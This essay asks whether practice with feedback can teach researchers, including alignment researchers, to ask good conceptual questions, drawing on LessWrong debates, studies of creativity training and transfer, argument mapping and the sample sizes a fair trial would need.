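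Blind re-reading doesn't help when the mentee has really changed her mind for a bad reason. Suppose she joins a group that regards talk about goals as old-fashioned, and a month later she drops her framing. Her record would look the same if she had found a counterexample. She should write down the argument that changed her mind, without saying who made it, and show it to someone who still holds the old view. If she can't state an argument, the mentor should attribute the revision to social influence and leave it out of her score. He should do the same when she drifts towards his own opinions, though he will find this harder to notice.

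An independent second framing is a better check on stable mistakes. The mentor gives the original confusion to another mentee who hasn't seen the first one's work. Suppose his framing is that a system has a goal if people predict it better by assuming it wants something than by working out its mechanism. The mentees then apply both framings to the same cases. The river has a goal under the first framing but not under the second, since nobody predicts a river better by imagining that it wants to reach the sea. The first mentee would have found her mistake the day they compared notes, without waiting a month or relying on a friend's chance remark.

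The comparison is less informative if the two framings agree on every case, because two people who have read the same essays may share a blind spot. Both are also working on a confusion that the mentor gave them, and neither gets feedback on whether it was worth spending a month on.

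## Can asking the right question be practised at all?

A mentor who gives two mentees the same confusion to work on has already decided which question deserves their time, so neither mentee practises making that decision. Some critics doubt that practice with feedback could teach that skill anyway.

aysja, a LessWrong user, gave the fullest version of this doubt in a 2023 comment on *Feedbackloop-first Rationality*. The comment uses "feedback loop" in an older, engineering sense, in which a loop has a goal state, a way of checking whether the system has reached it, and a way of moving the system closer. A thermostat has all three, and so do engineers who know what their product should do and try designs until one works. But in the early stages of a science, people don't know what they are aiming at. Most of the work is thinking of possibilities that nobody has considered, and this kind of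 loop can only choose among possibilities that somebody has already thought of.

### Darwin's missing hypothesis

When Charles Darwin boarded the *Beagle*, he assumed, like almost all naturalists of the time, that species were permanent and had separate origins. He did use feedback on the voyage, for example by trying to predict what rock formations he would find before he reached them, and aysja accepts that this habit may have helped him notice small differences that others missed. But aysja can't see what feedback could have steered him towards the idea that species change, which wasn't among the hypotheses he set out with. On this view, puzzles like those in *Thinking Physics* wouldn't have helped either, because somebody has already worked out what to ask.

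In another comment, aysja describes how Darwin, after deciding that species change, spent about a year and a half trying to work out why. Within a few months he saw that breeders change their animals by choosing which ones to breed from, but it took him about another year to see that natural conditions could have a similar selective effect. In the meantime he read, wrote and questioned breeders, and aysja doubts that he made any obvious, concrete progress. A mentor who expected weekly progress would have been worried.

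Darwin is a hand-picked example. Historians write little about naturalists who stayed confused for eighteen months and then gave up. Darwin's case shows that a long period of confusion can come before a great idea, but not how often it does, or whether a mentor could have shortened it.

### Formalising too early

The comment also claims that an emphasis on feedback does harm. Feedback loops require clear objectives, but researchers in a young field don't yet have the concepts to state them. They may have to stay confused for years about something they can't explain to anyone else. Other people tend to think the work is pointless, funding is harder to get, and most people find confusion unpleasant. This tempts researchers to replace their confusion with the closest idea that already has a formal definition. aysja thinks this is a large part of why so much science is now bad, but admits that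 the claim is bold and under-defended. Darwin and Sadi Carnot, who studied the efficiency of steam engines, founded their fields with books that contain little or no mathematics.

A mentee could easily make this mistake. Suppose she has spent a month wondering why a river doesn't have a goal, and her mentor asks every week what progress she has made. She could tell him she is still confused, or she could adopt a standard mathematical definition that lets her prove things. Under this definition, a system has a goal if its behaviour maximises a utility function, a rule that gives each outcome a score. But any behaviour maximises some utility function, such as one that gives 1 to whatever the system actually does and 0 to everything else. The river therefore has a goal under this definition, and she has stopped working on her original question. Her proofs may all be correct, so she gets excellent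 feedback even though she is answering the wrong question.

John Wentworth, who posts as johnswentworth, has advice that would have helped her. He thinks a mathematical translation of an intuition should include what the intuition contains and nothing more. If she believes only that some quantity rises as *x* goes from 0 to 1, she should write that *f* is increasing, not that *f*(*x*) = *x*², which also implies that halving *x* cuts the quantity to a quarter. By the same rule, a definition of a goal has to leave out the river if her intuition does.

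### Raemon's reply

Raemon agreed with much of this, and has spent a lot of time trying to make LessWrong a place where people can explore early ideas without justifying every step. But he proposed questions with quickly checkable answers as training exercises, and didn't mean that researchers should choose their research questions by the same standard.

He also thinks people are already neglecting harder problems and drifting towards machine learning experiments, where it is easier to show that they are doing something real. The usual alternative is to explore one direction for months or years and hope one's taste proves good. If those were the only two choices, he would want plenty of people to try the second, but he would find that rather sad. He wants people to learn to invent feedback for vague work without losing what matters about it. He expects this to be difficult but manageable,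 and says he would be extremely surprised if his critics spent a day on it and found nothing they considered worth trying.

He agreed that physics puzzles were inadequate, and said that if he didn't have much better exercises within six months, he would regard the project as failing and probably give up. About two years later, he reported that he had spent six or seven months working on it full-time and had run six workshops, averaging four people each. Participants paid $200 for the first workshop. They said at the time that it was worth $800 on average, and six months later $1,100, although a few decided it hadn't been very valuable. Early responses suggested that the second workshop would get a lower rating.

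These figures are a reasonable guide to whether he should run more workshops, but they don't show that the workshops help anybody ask better questions. He wanted to train research taste but ended up measuring satisfaction. That is close to what aysja feared, though an honest trainer with no better measure would probably have done the same.

### What each side has to assume

A second critic, probably Adam Scholl, agreed with aysja. Most people he had seen practising with quick feedback were working on trivial things, such as simple video games or science problems that others had already solved, and he doubted that this was a coincidence. But he raised Michael Faraday as a counterexample. Faraday got excellent feedback from his experiments on electricity and was also extremely good at finding the next question, in a field without an established theory. The critic had expected a trade-off between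 the two, and he conceded that his view might be missing something.

It may overlook that feedback doesn't need a target. In Faraday's lectures on the candle, as aysja describes them, he keeps pointing out something odd and asking what happens if we change it, without measuring his distance from a goal. Each change showed him something he hadn't expected, which led to his next question and was a sign that the last one had been good.

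Another example comes from aysja's own comments, which mention an essay on thought experiments by the historian of science Thomas Kuhn. Young children treat the height of water in a glass as the amount of water. If someone pours the water into a taller, thinner glass in front of them, they think there is now more of it. Eventually the ideas of height and amount come into conflict, and the children learn from experience to separate them, even though they had no concept of volume to aim at.

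So the premise that feedback always needs a known target is doubtful even for research. It is weaker still for training, because the mentor can know the target when the learner doesn't. A student seeing the kidney stone figures for the first time hasn't thought to ask what would happen if every patient had the same treatment, but her mentor can show her afterwards how close she came to that question. Nobody could have given Darwin this kind of feedback on the origin of species, which had no accepted explanation yet, but somebody could have given it to him on an older discovery. To show that this would have been useless, aysja needs a further premise, that rediscovering old framings doesn't help people find new ones. Raemon needs the opposite premise, and he also has to assume that people who practise on checkable exercises won't come to prefer checkable research. Neither offers much evidence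 for these assumptions.

In the comment, aysja explicitly leaves open the possibility that people can improve at asking questions, but suspects that the ability depends on intense curiosity, a sense that one's leads are promising, and playful thinking, and that feedback loops don't train these, at least when the loops are the main focus. The disagreement is therefore partly about whether a trainer should begin with feedback or with curiosity.

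Scholl discussed a related question with Lucas Teixeira, who helped run a programme for researchers at PIBBSS, an AI safety organisation. Scholl wrote that the most important work in founding new sciences usually involved evidence from the world, but in ways very unlike the normal scientific practice of the time. He found it hard to imagine Darwin, Carnot or Claude Shannon describing their work as dependent on immediate feedback. Teixeira replied, in *All of Adam Scholl's Comments + Replies*, that he would be surprised if Carnot and Shannon hadn't benefited from the practical industrial advances of their day. He thinks communities that value quick evidence produce more new concepts.

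Both could be right. Carnot had plenty of steam engines to think about, but he could not have learned from them within a week that he was right to ask about the greatest efficiency any engine could have. If his case is typical, a mentor should perhaps worry less about marking a mentee's questions and more about giving her interesting things to look at.

### Art students who took longer to choose

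In the 1960s, the psychologists Jacob Getzels and Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi studied this sort of ability in 31 young male fine art students in Chicago. They put 27 objects on a table and asked each student to choose some, arrange them on a second table and draw them. As the students decided what to draw, the researchers recorded how many objects each one handled, how closely he examined them and how unusual his choices were. Art experts later rated the drawings.

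The students who handled more objects, explored them more and chose less common ones made drawings that the experts considered more original, with a correlation of about 0.5. The link with craftsmanship was weaker, which makes sense because a student can draw a dull arrangement well. With 31 students, the confidence interval for a correlation of 0.5 is roughly 0.2 to 0.7, so the relationship is probably real but its size is uncertain.

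Getzels and Csikszentmihalyi traced the students about seven years later. Many had given up art, and a few were exhibiting in good galleries. Their behaviour at the two tables still correlated with their success, at about 0.3, and a modest relationship remained about eighteen years after the original study. But with only 31 people, a correlation of 0.3 has a confidence interval from about −0.1 to 0.6, so the true correlation could be zero. Success in art also depends on critics and dealers, whose predictions about an artist can make his reputation.

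Getzels and Csikszentmihalyi didn't train anybody, which is the larger limitation for mentors. They found that people differ in how they look for a problem, and that the difference may last. The students who explored more may have been more curious, as aysja would expect. To find out whether exploring helps, someone would have to persuade the students who explored less to handle more objects, then see whether their drawings improved.

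### Telling people to restate the problem

Michael Mumford, Roni Reiter-Palmon and their colleagues have come closer to doing this by studying problem construction, the stage at which a person works out what an ill-defined problem is about. In a typical experiment, students restate a messy everyday or business problem in several ways and then propose a solution, which judges rate for quality and originality.

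Redmond, Mumford and Teach (1993) had students design an advertising campaign under a leader who followed a script. When the leader got the students to think about the problem in different ways before starting, their campaigns were better and more original. Reiter-Palmon, Mumford and two co-authors (1997) found that students who were good at constructing problems also produced better and more original solutions to everyday problems.

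The first result is more useful because the researchers changed what people did. But it shows the effect of a prompt, not necessarily a skill that the students kept. If a leader has to remind them every time, they have learned little. The second result is again about differences between people, and such differences seem to be small. A 2020 review that pooled around 40 studies found an average correlation of about 0.2 between problem finding and other measures of creativity, so one accounts for only 4 or 5 per cent of the variance in the other.

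There is some evidence from actual training. In 1982, Min Basadur and two co-authors reported a field experiment in an industrial research organisation. Some employees took a short course in creative problem solving, which included finding problems as well as solving them, while others had a placebo session or no training. The trained employees did better at problem finding straight afterwards and two weeks later, back at work. Two weeks is a short follow-up, but the participants had real problems to look for.

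Scott, Leritz and Mumford (2004) combined the results of 70 studies of creativity training. They expressed each effect as the difference between the average scores of trained and untrained people, divided by the standard deviation. The last column of the table converts this into the share of untrained people whom the average trained person would outscore, if scores follow a bell curve.

| Outcome | Examples of what the studies measured | Effect size | Untrained people beaten |
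|---|---|---|---|
| Problem solving | Original solutions to new problems | 0.84 | 80% |
| Divergent thinking | Number, variety and unusualness of ideas | 0.75 | 77% |
| Performance | Creative products | 0.35 | 64% |
| Attitudes and behaviour | Openness to new ideas, attempts to be creative | 0.24 | 59% |
| All outcomes | | 0.68 | 75% |

Scott and her co-authors also found that courses that taught people to identify problems tended to have larger effects. This is encouraging, but the courses differed in many other ways, and which of them taught this skill was not decided at random.

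The outcome measures are the main weakness. A divergent thinking test might ask for as many uses for a brick as possible, and many courses have people practise producing long lists of ideas, so the students would be practising for the test. The effect is less than half as large for finished products, which are more like research. Even there, a judge normally rates the product shortly after the student makes it, and that rating, like a mentor's grade, doesn't show whether the student asked the right question.

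The average effect reported for creativity training is probably also too high. Ut Na Sio and Hugues Lortie-Forgues (2024) collected 169 studies of such training, many of them unpublished, and found an average effect of 0.53 standard deviations. Studies that find no effect are less likely to be published, and when they corrected for this, the estimate fell to about 0.3. With an effect of that size, the average trained person would score higher than about 62 per cent of untrained people. They also found that many studies had seriously flawed methods, and that methods had hardly improved in fifty years.

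So training can probably make people somewhat better at producing ideas, and it may help if the training covers the problem as well as the solution. But the problems in these experiments are hard only because they are messy. Nobody in these studies spent long periods unsure whether the central word in the question meant anything. A student who has to sell a new product, for example, understands what a customer is.

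### One frame at a time

Wentworth's *Framing Practicum* (2021) is a series of exercises aimed more directly at this skill. He thinks that much of the value of mathematics comes from frames, which suggest what to ask, approximate and ignore. The hard part is noticing that a frame applies. Each exercise therefore teaches one frame, and the learner has to find three examples of it unlike any she has seen before. In an optional second part, she considers the questions that the frame suggests about each example.

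One exercise is on stable equilibrium, the state to which a system returns after a disturbance. If someone pokes a marble at the bottom of a bowl, it settles at the bottom again. The learner should think of this frame when something keeps going back to normal, or stays suspiciously constant despite short-term noise. The frame is a reason to ignore the disturbances and ask what would change the state the system returns to. The learner has about 15 to 30 minutes to come up with examples, which don't have to be good or useful.

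Suppose a mentee writes down these three:

1. The queues at a row of supermarket tills stay about the same length.
2. A book stays where it is on a shelf.
3. A research group has a high opinion of one of its own ideas.

She tests each example by imagining a disturbance. If a shopper with a full trolley holds up one queue, newcomers join the others and the lengths even out, so the first example works. If she slides the book along the shelf, it stays in its new place, so she knows within seconds that the second fails. The third seems to work, because after a visiting critic shakes everyone's confidence, a month of lunches together restores it.

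Readers who posted their answers got the same kind of feedback. One suggested the weight of a very heavy rock. Another pointed out that mud caked on the rock will eventually fall off, but a piece broken off won't grow back, so the rock returns to its old weight only after gaining weight. This is a good correction, and the first reader could have found it alone by testing one more change to the rock.

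The mentee then asks what the frame suggests about her third example. A second visiting critic would be another poke, while hiring two people from a rival school might tip the bowl. In ten minutes, her question has changed from how to write a more convincing critique of the group's idea to what keeps bringing the group back to it.

The exercise doesn't show her whether the new question is better than the old one. The group may return to its opinion because its members talk mostly to one another, or because the critics are wrong and a month is long enough to see why. Both explanations fit the frame, so she could spend weeks studying the group's social habits when she should be checking its arguments.

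Other people may not help her much with this. Wentworth asked readers to build on one another's ideas instead of tearing them apart, and said he would upvote every complete answer by default, even if parts were wrong. He did this because people are afraid to post mistakes in public. The rule is sensible for beginners, but it removes some of the criticism a more advanced learner needs.

At least one reader practised something more like problem framing than recognition. The reader started by picking a situation, such as eating lunch, and trying to argue that it was a stable equilibrium. This became much easier once they saw that they could decide what was inside the system. If cooking is outside it, lunch reliably ends with empty plates and full stomachs. Someone who runs a restaurant would draw the boundary differently, because she wants to keep a steady stock of food. Which description of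 the same events is useful depends on its purpose.

Because each exercise is about one frame, the learner always knows which one to look for, but in research she won't. After she has learned ten frames, a mentor could give her twenty unlabelled situations and ask which frame helps with each. An experiment by Doug Rohrer and Kelli Taylor (2007) suggests that mixed practice helps. They taught college students to calculate the volumes of four unfamiliar solids. Students who practised one formula at a time did better during practice than those who practised all four mixed together, but a week later the mixed group got 63 per cent of the test problems right and the other group 20 per cent. The study was tiny, and its problems had correct answers, whereas the mentor's choice of frame would be an opinion for some of the twenty situations.

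Darwin's second step was partly an act of recognition, which is a reason not to dismiss all this as recognising old ideas, even if aysja might say early science can't rely on that. He knew how selection worked on farms, and it took him about a year to see the same pattern in the wild. The two cases didn't look alike, because a breeder selects deliberately and a cold winter doesn't. Someone who had spent years looking for familiar patterns in unlikely places might have seen it sooner. His first step, noticing that species change, is harder to imagine as an exercise of this kind, because it began with small differences between animals and not with a frame he was trying to apply.

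### Looking without a score

Logan Strohl, another writer on LessWrong, teaches a method that might suit the first step better. Strohl calls it naturalism, after the naturalists who went out and looked at animals and plants, and its central claim is that knowing the world takes patient and direct observation. A learner starts with something she is curious about, but doesn't try to answer a question about it. She looks for the kind of moment in her own experience that might teach her most about the topic. Then she practises noticing such moments as they happen, perhaps marking each one with a tap of the fingers. Once she notices them reliably, she collects detailed descriptions of them, and only then tries doing something differently.

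Suppose a mentee is curious about the phrase "the model wants". For two weeks, she writes down what has just happened each time she or a colleague uses the phrase or something like it, without first defining "wants". She might find that people hardly ever use it when a system does what they expected, but do use it when the system has got round an obstacle or when they are annoyed. She had no such hypothesis when she started, and she now has forty notes and a new question, which is whether "wants" describes the system or the speaker's surprise.

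Wentworth and Strohl teach almost opposite methods. In Wentworth's exercise, the learner takes a frame and looks for things that fit it, and she can tell quickly when one doesn't. Strohl's learner tries to put her frames aside, and nothing counts as a right answer. This protects her from the pressure to formalise quickly, but it also removes almost every check on her progress. She could fill notebooks for a year and feel that she understood more and more, but that feeling is poor evidence of understanding, as Kahneman learned from assessing officer candidates. No controlled test of either method seems to exist, so the evidence for both is mainly what Wentworth, Strohl and their students report.

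A mentee can write down what she expects to find before she starts looking, then compare this with her notes at the end. Darwin did much the same when he predicted the rocks he would find at his next stop. This would be safer than having a mentor score the notes, for example by counting each week's surprising observations, because the mentee would soon start writing notes to raise her score. The number of correct expectations shouldn't be used as a score either, because a week in which every one turns out wrong may be the best week she has.

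## Does practice on problems with answers help with problems that have none?

A mentor who sets the kidney stone puzzle hopes the learner will later ask better questions about other subjects, including questions nobody has answered. Every exercise with an answer key depends on transfer, which is improvement on a task the learner hasn't practised.

Psychologists speak of near transfer between very similar tasks and far transfer between tasks that seem to have little in common. A mechanic who learned on one engine needs only near transfer to repair a slightly newer model. If playing chess made someone better at planning a business, that would be far transfer.

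Susan Barnett and Stephen Ceci argue in *When and where do we apply what we learn* (2002) that a century of research had settled little about far transfer, because researchers hadn't specified how their tasks differed and so compared unlike things. They think it is misguided to look for a single figure for the size of far transfer, and they describe nine dimensions along which tasks can differ. The table compares a physics puzzle with an open alignment question on seven of these dimensions.

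| Dimension | Physics puzzle | Open alignment question |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Heat, forces, motion | Goals, agents, deception |
| Place | A workshop or a kitchen table | An office |
| Time since learning | Minutes or days | Months or years |
| Purpose | Practice | A job, with a reputation at stake |
| Social setting | Alone or with a partner | Among colleagues who have opinions |
| Form | Choose from printed options | Write several pages |
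| Prompting | The exercise tells her to look for her confusion | Nobody tells her |

The two tasks differ on nearly every row, but a mentor can make them more alike one row at a time. For instance, finding the flaw in an old alignment proposal matches open problems in subject and nearly in form. But its answer key is less reliable than a physics textbook's, so the mentor has to balance the reliability of the answers against similarity to open problems.

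### Chess, music and memory

Chess masters and expert musicians are, on average, more intelligent than other people, and some researchers concluded that chess or music lessons would make children better at mathematics and reading. *Does Far Transfer Exist* (Sala and Gobet, 2017) pooled studies of chess lessons, music lessons and working-memory training, in which people practise holding information in mind while they use it. The benefits were small to moderate, and they were smaller in better experiments.

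The most important difference between the experiments was the comparison group. Children in a passive control group carry on as usual, while those in an active control group get some other new activity. A child given a term of special lessons may try harder on the final test because somebody took an interest in her, and only an active control group can separate this from the effect of chess. *Cognitive Training* summarises later analyses by the same two psychologists. The table compares those results, in standard deviations, with the averages from their separate reviews of each kind of training.

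| Training | Average benefit on other skills, all studies | Benefit against active controls |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | 0.34 | Too few studies, but apparently none |
| Music | 0.16 | Close to zero |
| Working memory | 0.12 | Close to zero |

They also found a benefit close to zero for video games. Practice can improve performance on similar tasks, which is called near transfer. *There is No Supporting Evidence for a Far Transfer*, a review written for sports scientists, draws on a meta-analysis of meta-analyses. In it, people who trained their working memory got better at other memory tasks, but not at reasoning or language once the researchers had corrected for placebo effects and publication bias.

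This record is strong evidence against the idea that thinking hard about any subject makes a person a better thinker. Raemon found similar conclusions intimidating when a colleague showed them to him in 2023, but he remarked that the research mostly tested hopes he had never held, such as that learning Latin would help with mathematics. He has a point, since nobody in the chess studies expected openings to teach a method for fractions. A mentor who teaches a learner to ask "what would happen if every patient had the same treatment?" is at least teaching a question the learner could use on other problems.

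### Remembering to use an idea

People who have learned the solution to one problem may still not use it on another. In the early 1980s, Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak gave students a puzzle about a doctor who has to destroy a tumour with rays that, at full strength, would also destroy the healthy tissue in their path. About one student in ten found the solution, which is to aim several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour. Other students first read a story about a general who captures a fortress by sending small groups of soldiers down several roads at once. About three in ten of them solved the puzzle, and roughly three quarters did when the experimenters hinted that the story might help.

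Nearly half the students therefore understood the idea well enough to use it but didn't notice that it applied. Noticing this is the skill in the last row of the first table, and most exercises give no practice in it, because a learner who opens a book of physics puzzles already knows what sort of thinking they require. Gick and Holyoak also found that students noticed more often after comparing two stories with the same structure. A mentor could therefore follow the kidney stones with the airlines and ask what the two have in common.

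A commenter on *Rationality Research Report*, Raemon's account of his work in early 2024, objects that students in such experiments have only just met the idea. Drawing on a book by Douglas Hofstadter and Emmanuel Sander, the commenter argues that people who know a subject deeply apply it everywhere, as economists do when they find supply and demand in unlikely situations. If that is right, a learner should probably master a few framings instead of sampling fifty.

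The evidence on teaching general rules is more encouraging. Geoffrey Fong, David Krantz and Richard Nisbett (1986) found that briefly teaching people that small samples are unreliable improved their reasoning about everyday problems, including kinds that the teaching hadn't covered. In one study, the researchers telephoned students on a statistics course, pretending to run a survey about sport, and asked why the best new baseball players usually do worse in their second year. Students called at the end of the course were more likely to mention chance than those called at the beginning. The call differed from the course in place, purpose and form, and nobody had told the students to think about statistics.

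*Transfer Learning in Humans*, a review posted on LessWrong in April 2024, concludes that far transfer is hard to achieve. The most promising ways it identifies to encourage far transfer are practising at the edge of one's ability and making many mistakes, studying those mistakes afterwards, learning from programmes modelled on experts' unspoken knowledge, and talking about one's strategies while practising.

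### Mapping arguments

The closest test of deliberate practice on reasoning in words comes from the philosopher Tim van Gelder, who explicitly based his programme at the University of Melbourne on Ericsson's ideas. Students drew argument maps, diagrams with a claim at the top and the reasons and objections beneath it. For example, someone mapping the argument that a machine with a task will resist being switched off would write "it can't finish the task if it is off" under the claim. She would then see that the argument also needs "it knows that it can be switched off", which people usually leave unsaid.

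Van Gelder, Melanie Bissett and Geoff Cumming (2004) reported two studies in which students practised for twelve weeks while a computer logged how much they did. The students took a multiple-choice test of critical thinking before and after, and improved by about 0.8 standard deviations, several times what students normally gain in a semester at university. Those who practised more tended to improve more. But the researchers didn't randomly assign any students to a course without the maps, so part of the gain could come from taking the test twice, or from the sort of student who chooses such a course.

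Simon Cullen and three co-authors (2018) compared students in a twelve-week Princeton seminar with a control group. The seminar students met weekly to analyse passages from philosophy papers, mapped arguments for homework and got individual feedback every week. Both groups took the logical reasoning part of the American law school admission test, in which each question gives a short argument and asks, for example, what it assumes or where it goes wrong. The seminar students gained 0.71 standard deviations more than the control group, with a confidence interval of 0.37 to 1.04, so the average seminar student improved more than about 76 per cent of the controls. Graders who did not know who had written which essay also rated the seminar's final essays 0.87 standard deviations higher than those from a parallel lecture course.

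The essay results are more interesting, because students can't pass an essay by learning multiple-choice tricks. But the seminar students had chosen the seminar, and they got weekly personal attention that a lecture audience doesn't. The same problem made the chess studies look better than they were. A larger, randomised version would probably find a smaller effect, though it would be surprising if the whole gain disappeared.

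The tests measured how well students understood and criticised arguments that other people had written. In conceptual research, that corresponds to finding flaws, the part of the skill that had looked easiest to practise. Nobody tested whether the students could propose a new definition or choose a question, or retested them a year later. Even so, a mentor who wants an exercise with evidence behind it could reasonably ask students to map the argument of one alignment paper a week.

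### Raemon's programme

Raemon is after something more general than reading arguments well. In 2023, *Feedbackloop-first Rationality* gave his training five elements:

1. Do hard exercises in varied fields where it is obvious how well one did.
2. After each answer, work out how one could have thought better.
3. Find or design exercises closer to one's real goals.
4. Look for better feedback in one's actual work.
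5. Try things that seem vaguely helpful, even if one can't say why.

Raemon expects transfer only from people who can also do several things that puzzles alone don't teach: notice their own thoughts and test what happens when they change them, break a skill into parts, train the parts, and recognise which parts a new field needs. For example, he learned to cope with too much information at once by writing everything down while reading machine learning papers, and then used this skill on physics puzzles and in teaching. He predicts that someone who practises it in a single field will learn a narrow trick, while someone who practises it in several and compares them will manage better in a new one. Gick and Holyoak's experiments, in which people compared stories, give this some support.

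Raemon's early results were mixed. He needed about 40 hours over two weeks to get noticeably better at physics puzzles. *Raemon's Deliberate ("Purposeful?") Practice Club* describes a month he spent practising *Downwell*, a video game of quick reflexes that he had been failing to beat for years. He watched recordings of himself in slow motion, studied expert players and drilled separate skills. He felt he had learned a lot of little things, but he reached the fourth level in much the same state as before. He suspected that the daily variation in his tiredness was larger than his improvement in skill. Another member of the club had beaten one puzzle game without hints but got stuck halfway through a second, because the techniques only partly carried over.

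In early 2024 he spent six weeks developing a training programme and tried parts of it on scholars at MATS, which pairs new alignment researchers with mentors. He ran a one-day workshop and followed up individually with three scholars. By then he doubted that many people would put up with dozens of hours of drill, so he moved towards teaching people to make several plans and switch to a much better one, which he thought they could learn in about a week.

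Nine people came to the four-day workshop that followed, and two dropped out. According to the *“Fractal Strategy” workshop report*, the workshop's eight ratings averaged 5.5 on a scale where 4 meant about as worthwhile as whatever else the participants could have done. Nobody made a major change to a long-term plan, though Raemon wasn't sure that one workshop could be expected to achieve this. Raemon also had the impression that the separate skills hadn't formed a whole for most participants, though two found the framework quite cohesive.

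*Skills from a year of Purposeful Rationality Practice* lists the skills he thought most general after a year, including taking naps, keeping at least three hypotheses in play, working backwards from the goal, and recognising what it feels like to understand something. The last bears directly on conceptual work. At first he would check an answer when he could think of nothing more to do, and he was usually wrong. Later he learned to wait until his model was so clear that any other answer would have surprised him. He could use the answers in the physics book to learn when that feeling was reliable, but on an open question he would have no answer to check it against.

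There is a little evidence that the habits lasted. He had once estimated a 10 per cent chance that, in six months, he would have recently suggested to a colleague that they make several plans and choose the best. Six months later, he had done so several times that week. This shows that he remembered to use the skill, which Gick and Holyoak's students mostly failed to do, but not that his colleagues' plans improved.

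A reader who later nominated the list of skills for LessWrong's annual review had the impression that Raemon hadn't continued the work, although he was still writing about cruxes in 2026. Results from alignment fellowships are also scarce. *Report & retrospective on the Dovetail fellowship* describes a programme on the theory of agents whose participants spent most of their time getting up to speed and had little left for research, as in an earlier three-month project. None of these programmes seems to have published a comparison between trained people and similar untrained people.

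### Shared skills or local knowledge?

Sceptics such as aysja and Scholl suspect that practice on solved problems mainly makes people better at solved problems. A commenter on *Rationality Research Report* offered a possible reason. People in many fields break skills into subskills, but the commenter guessed that about 95 per cent of what makes this work in any one field is knowledge of that field. Without that knowledge, people end up with a long list of options and no way to choose among them, so practising the general habit would soon stop helping. The commenter also thought that most discoverers had simply been interested in the right thing at the right time, and that general principles could improve a field's weakest work but not its best.

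Raemon replied that some skills are useful in more places than others. Arithmetic doesn't make anyone better at unrelated tasks, but people can use it wherever there are quantities, if they also practise noticing where it applies. He said the same of asking what one's goal is, or admitting that a thought is inconvenient. He conceded that he didn't know whether he was raising the upper limit of people's ability.

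The baseball survey supports his view for definite rules. "Small samples are unreliable" is a short rule that holds in every subject. "Notice your confusion" is just as short, but to act on it a learner must tell real confusion from mere unfamiliarity, which may well depend on knowing the subject. Both men could be right about different items on Raemon's list.

Another LessWrong commenter accepts that such training can work but thinks that Raemon's version is far too light. The commenter could name only two people who had gone from unremarkable to impressive through deliberate self-training, Nate Soares and the alignment researcher Alex Turner. Both taught themselves a great deal of technical material and practised stopping at the points that most people gloss over. The commenter estimated that this takes a year or two of full-time effort, spread over three to five years. Two successes can't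 show that the method works, since nobody has counted the people who tried the same thing and failed. But if the estimate is right, a short workshop could fail even though the method is sound.

### What a fair trial would look like

Raemon's first draft of a trial, in *Feedbackloop-first Rationality*, is a good start. He would choose several fields with hard problems that have clear answers, as different from one another as possible, and have a large group work through them over a few months in random order. With three fields, it might look like this:

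| Group | First month | Second month | Third month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Physics | Finding software bugs | Legal puzzles |
| 2 | Finding software bugs | Legal puzzles | Physics |
| 3 | Legal puzzles | Physics | Finding software bugs |

Suppose Group 1 solves 45 per cent of its first physics problems and Group 2, which reaches the same problems two months later, solves 60 per cent. Since the problems are the same, Group 2 has probably carried something over from the other two fields. His plan also includes a control group that skips the programme.

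That group would be a passive control. *Adaptive working memory training does not produce transfer effects*, an experiment on memory, argues that the type of control group is the main reason studies of such training disagree. The controls in a trial of conceptual practice should therefore spend the same hours on something they also expect to help, such as reading alignment papers with a mentor. This would show whether the exercises are a better use of a mentee's time than what she would otherwise do. A second control group could solve the same puzzles but skip the reflection afterwards, to show which part of the programme works.

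The people who run the training shouldn't write the test. In *Rationality Research Report*, Raemon asks other people to prepare questions from fields he knows nothing about, so that he can't teach to the test even by accident. A gain on those questions would be impressive, but it wouldn't answer sceptics who accept that practice helps with solved problems and doubt that it helps with unsolved ones.

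The trial therefore needs to measure how well participants do on open alignment questions. The organisers could pick ten that experiments are likely to help answer within two or three years. For each question, participants would write down what they think the question really is, which distinction matters most and what would count as an answer. The organisers would remove the names and seal the responses. Once the results are in, graders who don't know who had the training would judge which responses had identified what mattered. Some of the questions would still be open, and for those the graders could offer only opinions.

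The analysis has to include everyone who starts, even those who quit. If struggling trainees leave and the organisers count only the rest, the training will look better than it is. Two of nine people left a four-day workshop, so the organisers of a two-year trial should expect to lose many more.

### Why noisy graders need so many participants

Suppose a trained and an untrained participant write about the same open question, and a grader who doesn't know who wrote which essay picks the better one. If the training had as large a benefit as the Princeton seminar, the trained participant's essay would be better about 70 per cent of the time, and a perfect grader would pick it that often.

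Real graders make mistakes, and their agreement with one another gives a rough idea of how many. If each picks the truly better essay with probability *q*, independently of the others, two graders agree when both are right or both are wrong:

*q*² + (1 − *q*)²

In TASTE, researchers agreed about 53 per cent of the time before discussion, which corresponds to a *q* of about 0.62. Such a grader picks the trained participant's essay when it is better and he sees this, or when it is worse and he gets it wrong:

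0.7 × 0.62 + 0.3 × 0.38 ≈ 0.55

An advantage of 70 to 30 has shrunk to 55 to 45, which is much harder to tell from a coin toss. The table gives the number of pairs a trial would need for an 80 per cent chance of a statistically significant result. The lower three agreement rates come from TASTE, and the two above 53 per cent apply only to judgements that researchers felt strongly confident about.

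| How often two graders agree | How often each is right | How often the trained participant's essay wins | Pairs needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 70% | 47 |
| 68% | 80% | 62% | 134 |
| 59% | 71% | 58% | 270 |
| 53% | 62% | 55% | 815 |

With ordinary graders, the trial would need more than 1,600 people. If the training helped only half as much, so that the trained participant's essay was better 60 per cent of the time, the trial would need about four times as many. The graders may have been guessing, since 53 per cent is so close to chance, and in that case no number of participants would be enough.

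Several graders can vote on each pair. If five graders are each right 62 per cent of the time, their majority vote is right about 72 per cent of the time, and the trial needs about 250 pairs. But the graders would have to make about 1,250 comparisons in total, and voting corrects only the errors they don't share.

Raemon's six workshops had about 24 participants, enough for 12 pairs. Even with a perfect grader, a trial with 12 pairs would miss a 70 per cent advantage about three times out of four. The workshops were therefore too small to show whether they improved anyone's research, however well he ran them. He has said that some people ask why he hasn't done a randomised trial, and others tell him it would cost too much. He now thinks it more useful for participants to track whether the training helps with their own jobs, because a trial gives only an average. Tracking may be enough for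 someone deciding whether to keep a habit, but it is weak evidence for a fellowship deciding how to spend three months of everyone's time, because people who have just worked hard at something tend to feel that it helped.

The cheapest first step is a trial with outcomes that graders can score reliably. It could test whether practice in some fields helps with problems in a new one, and then whether trained participants find more flaws in unfamiliar alignment proposals, since researchers agree much more when judging objections than when judging ideas. About a hundred people might be enough for both tests if the benefit is large. If neither test showed a benefit after a few months of serious practice, few funders would want to pay for the years and the hundreds of participants that the open questions require.
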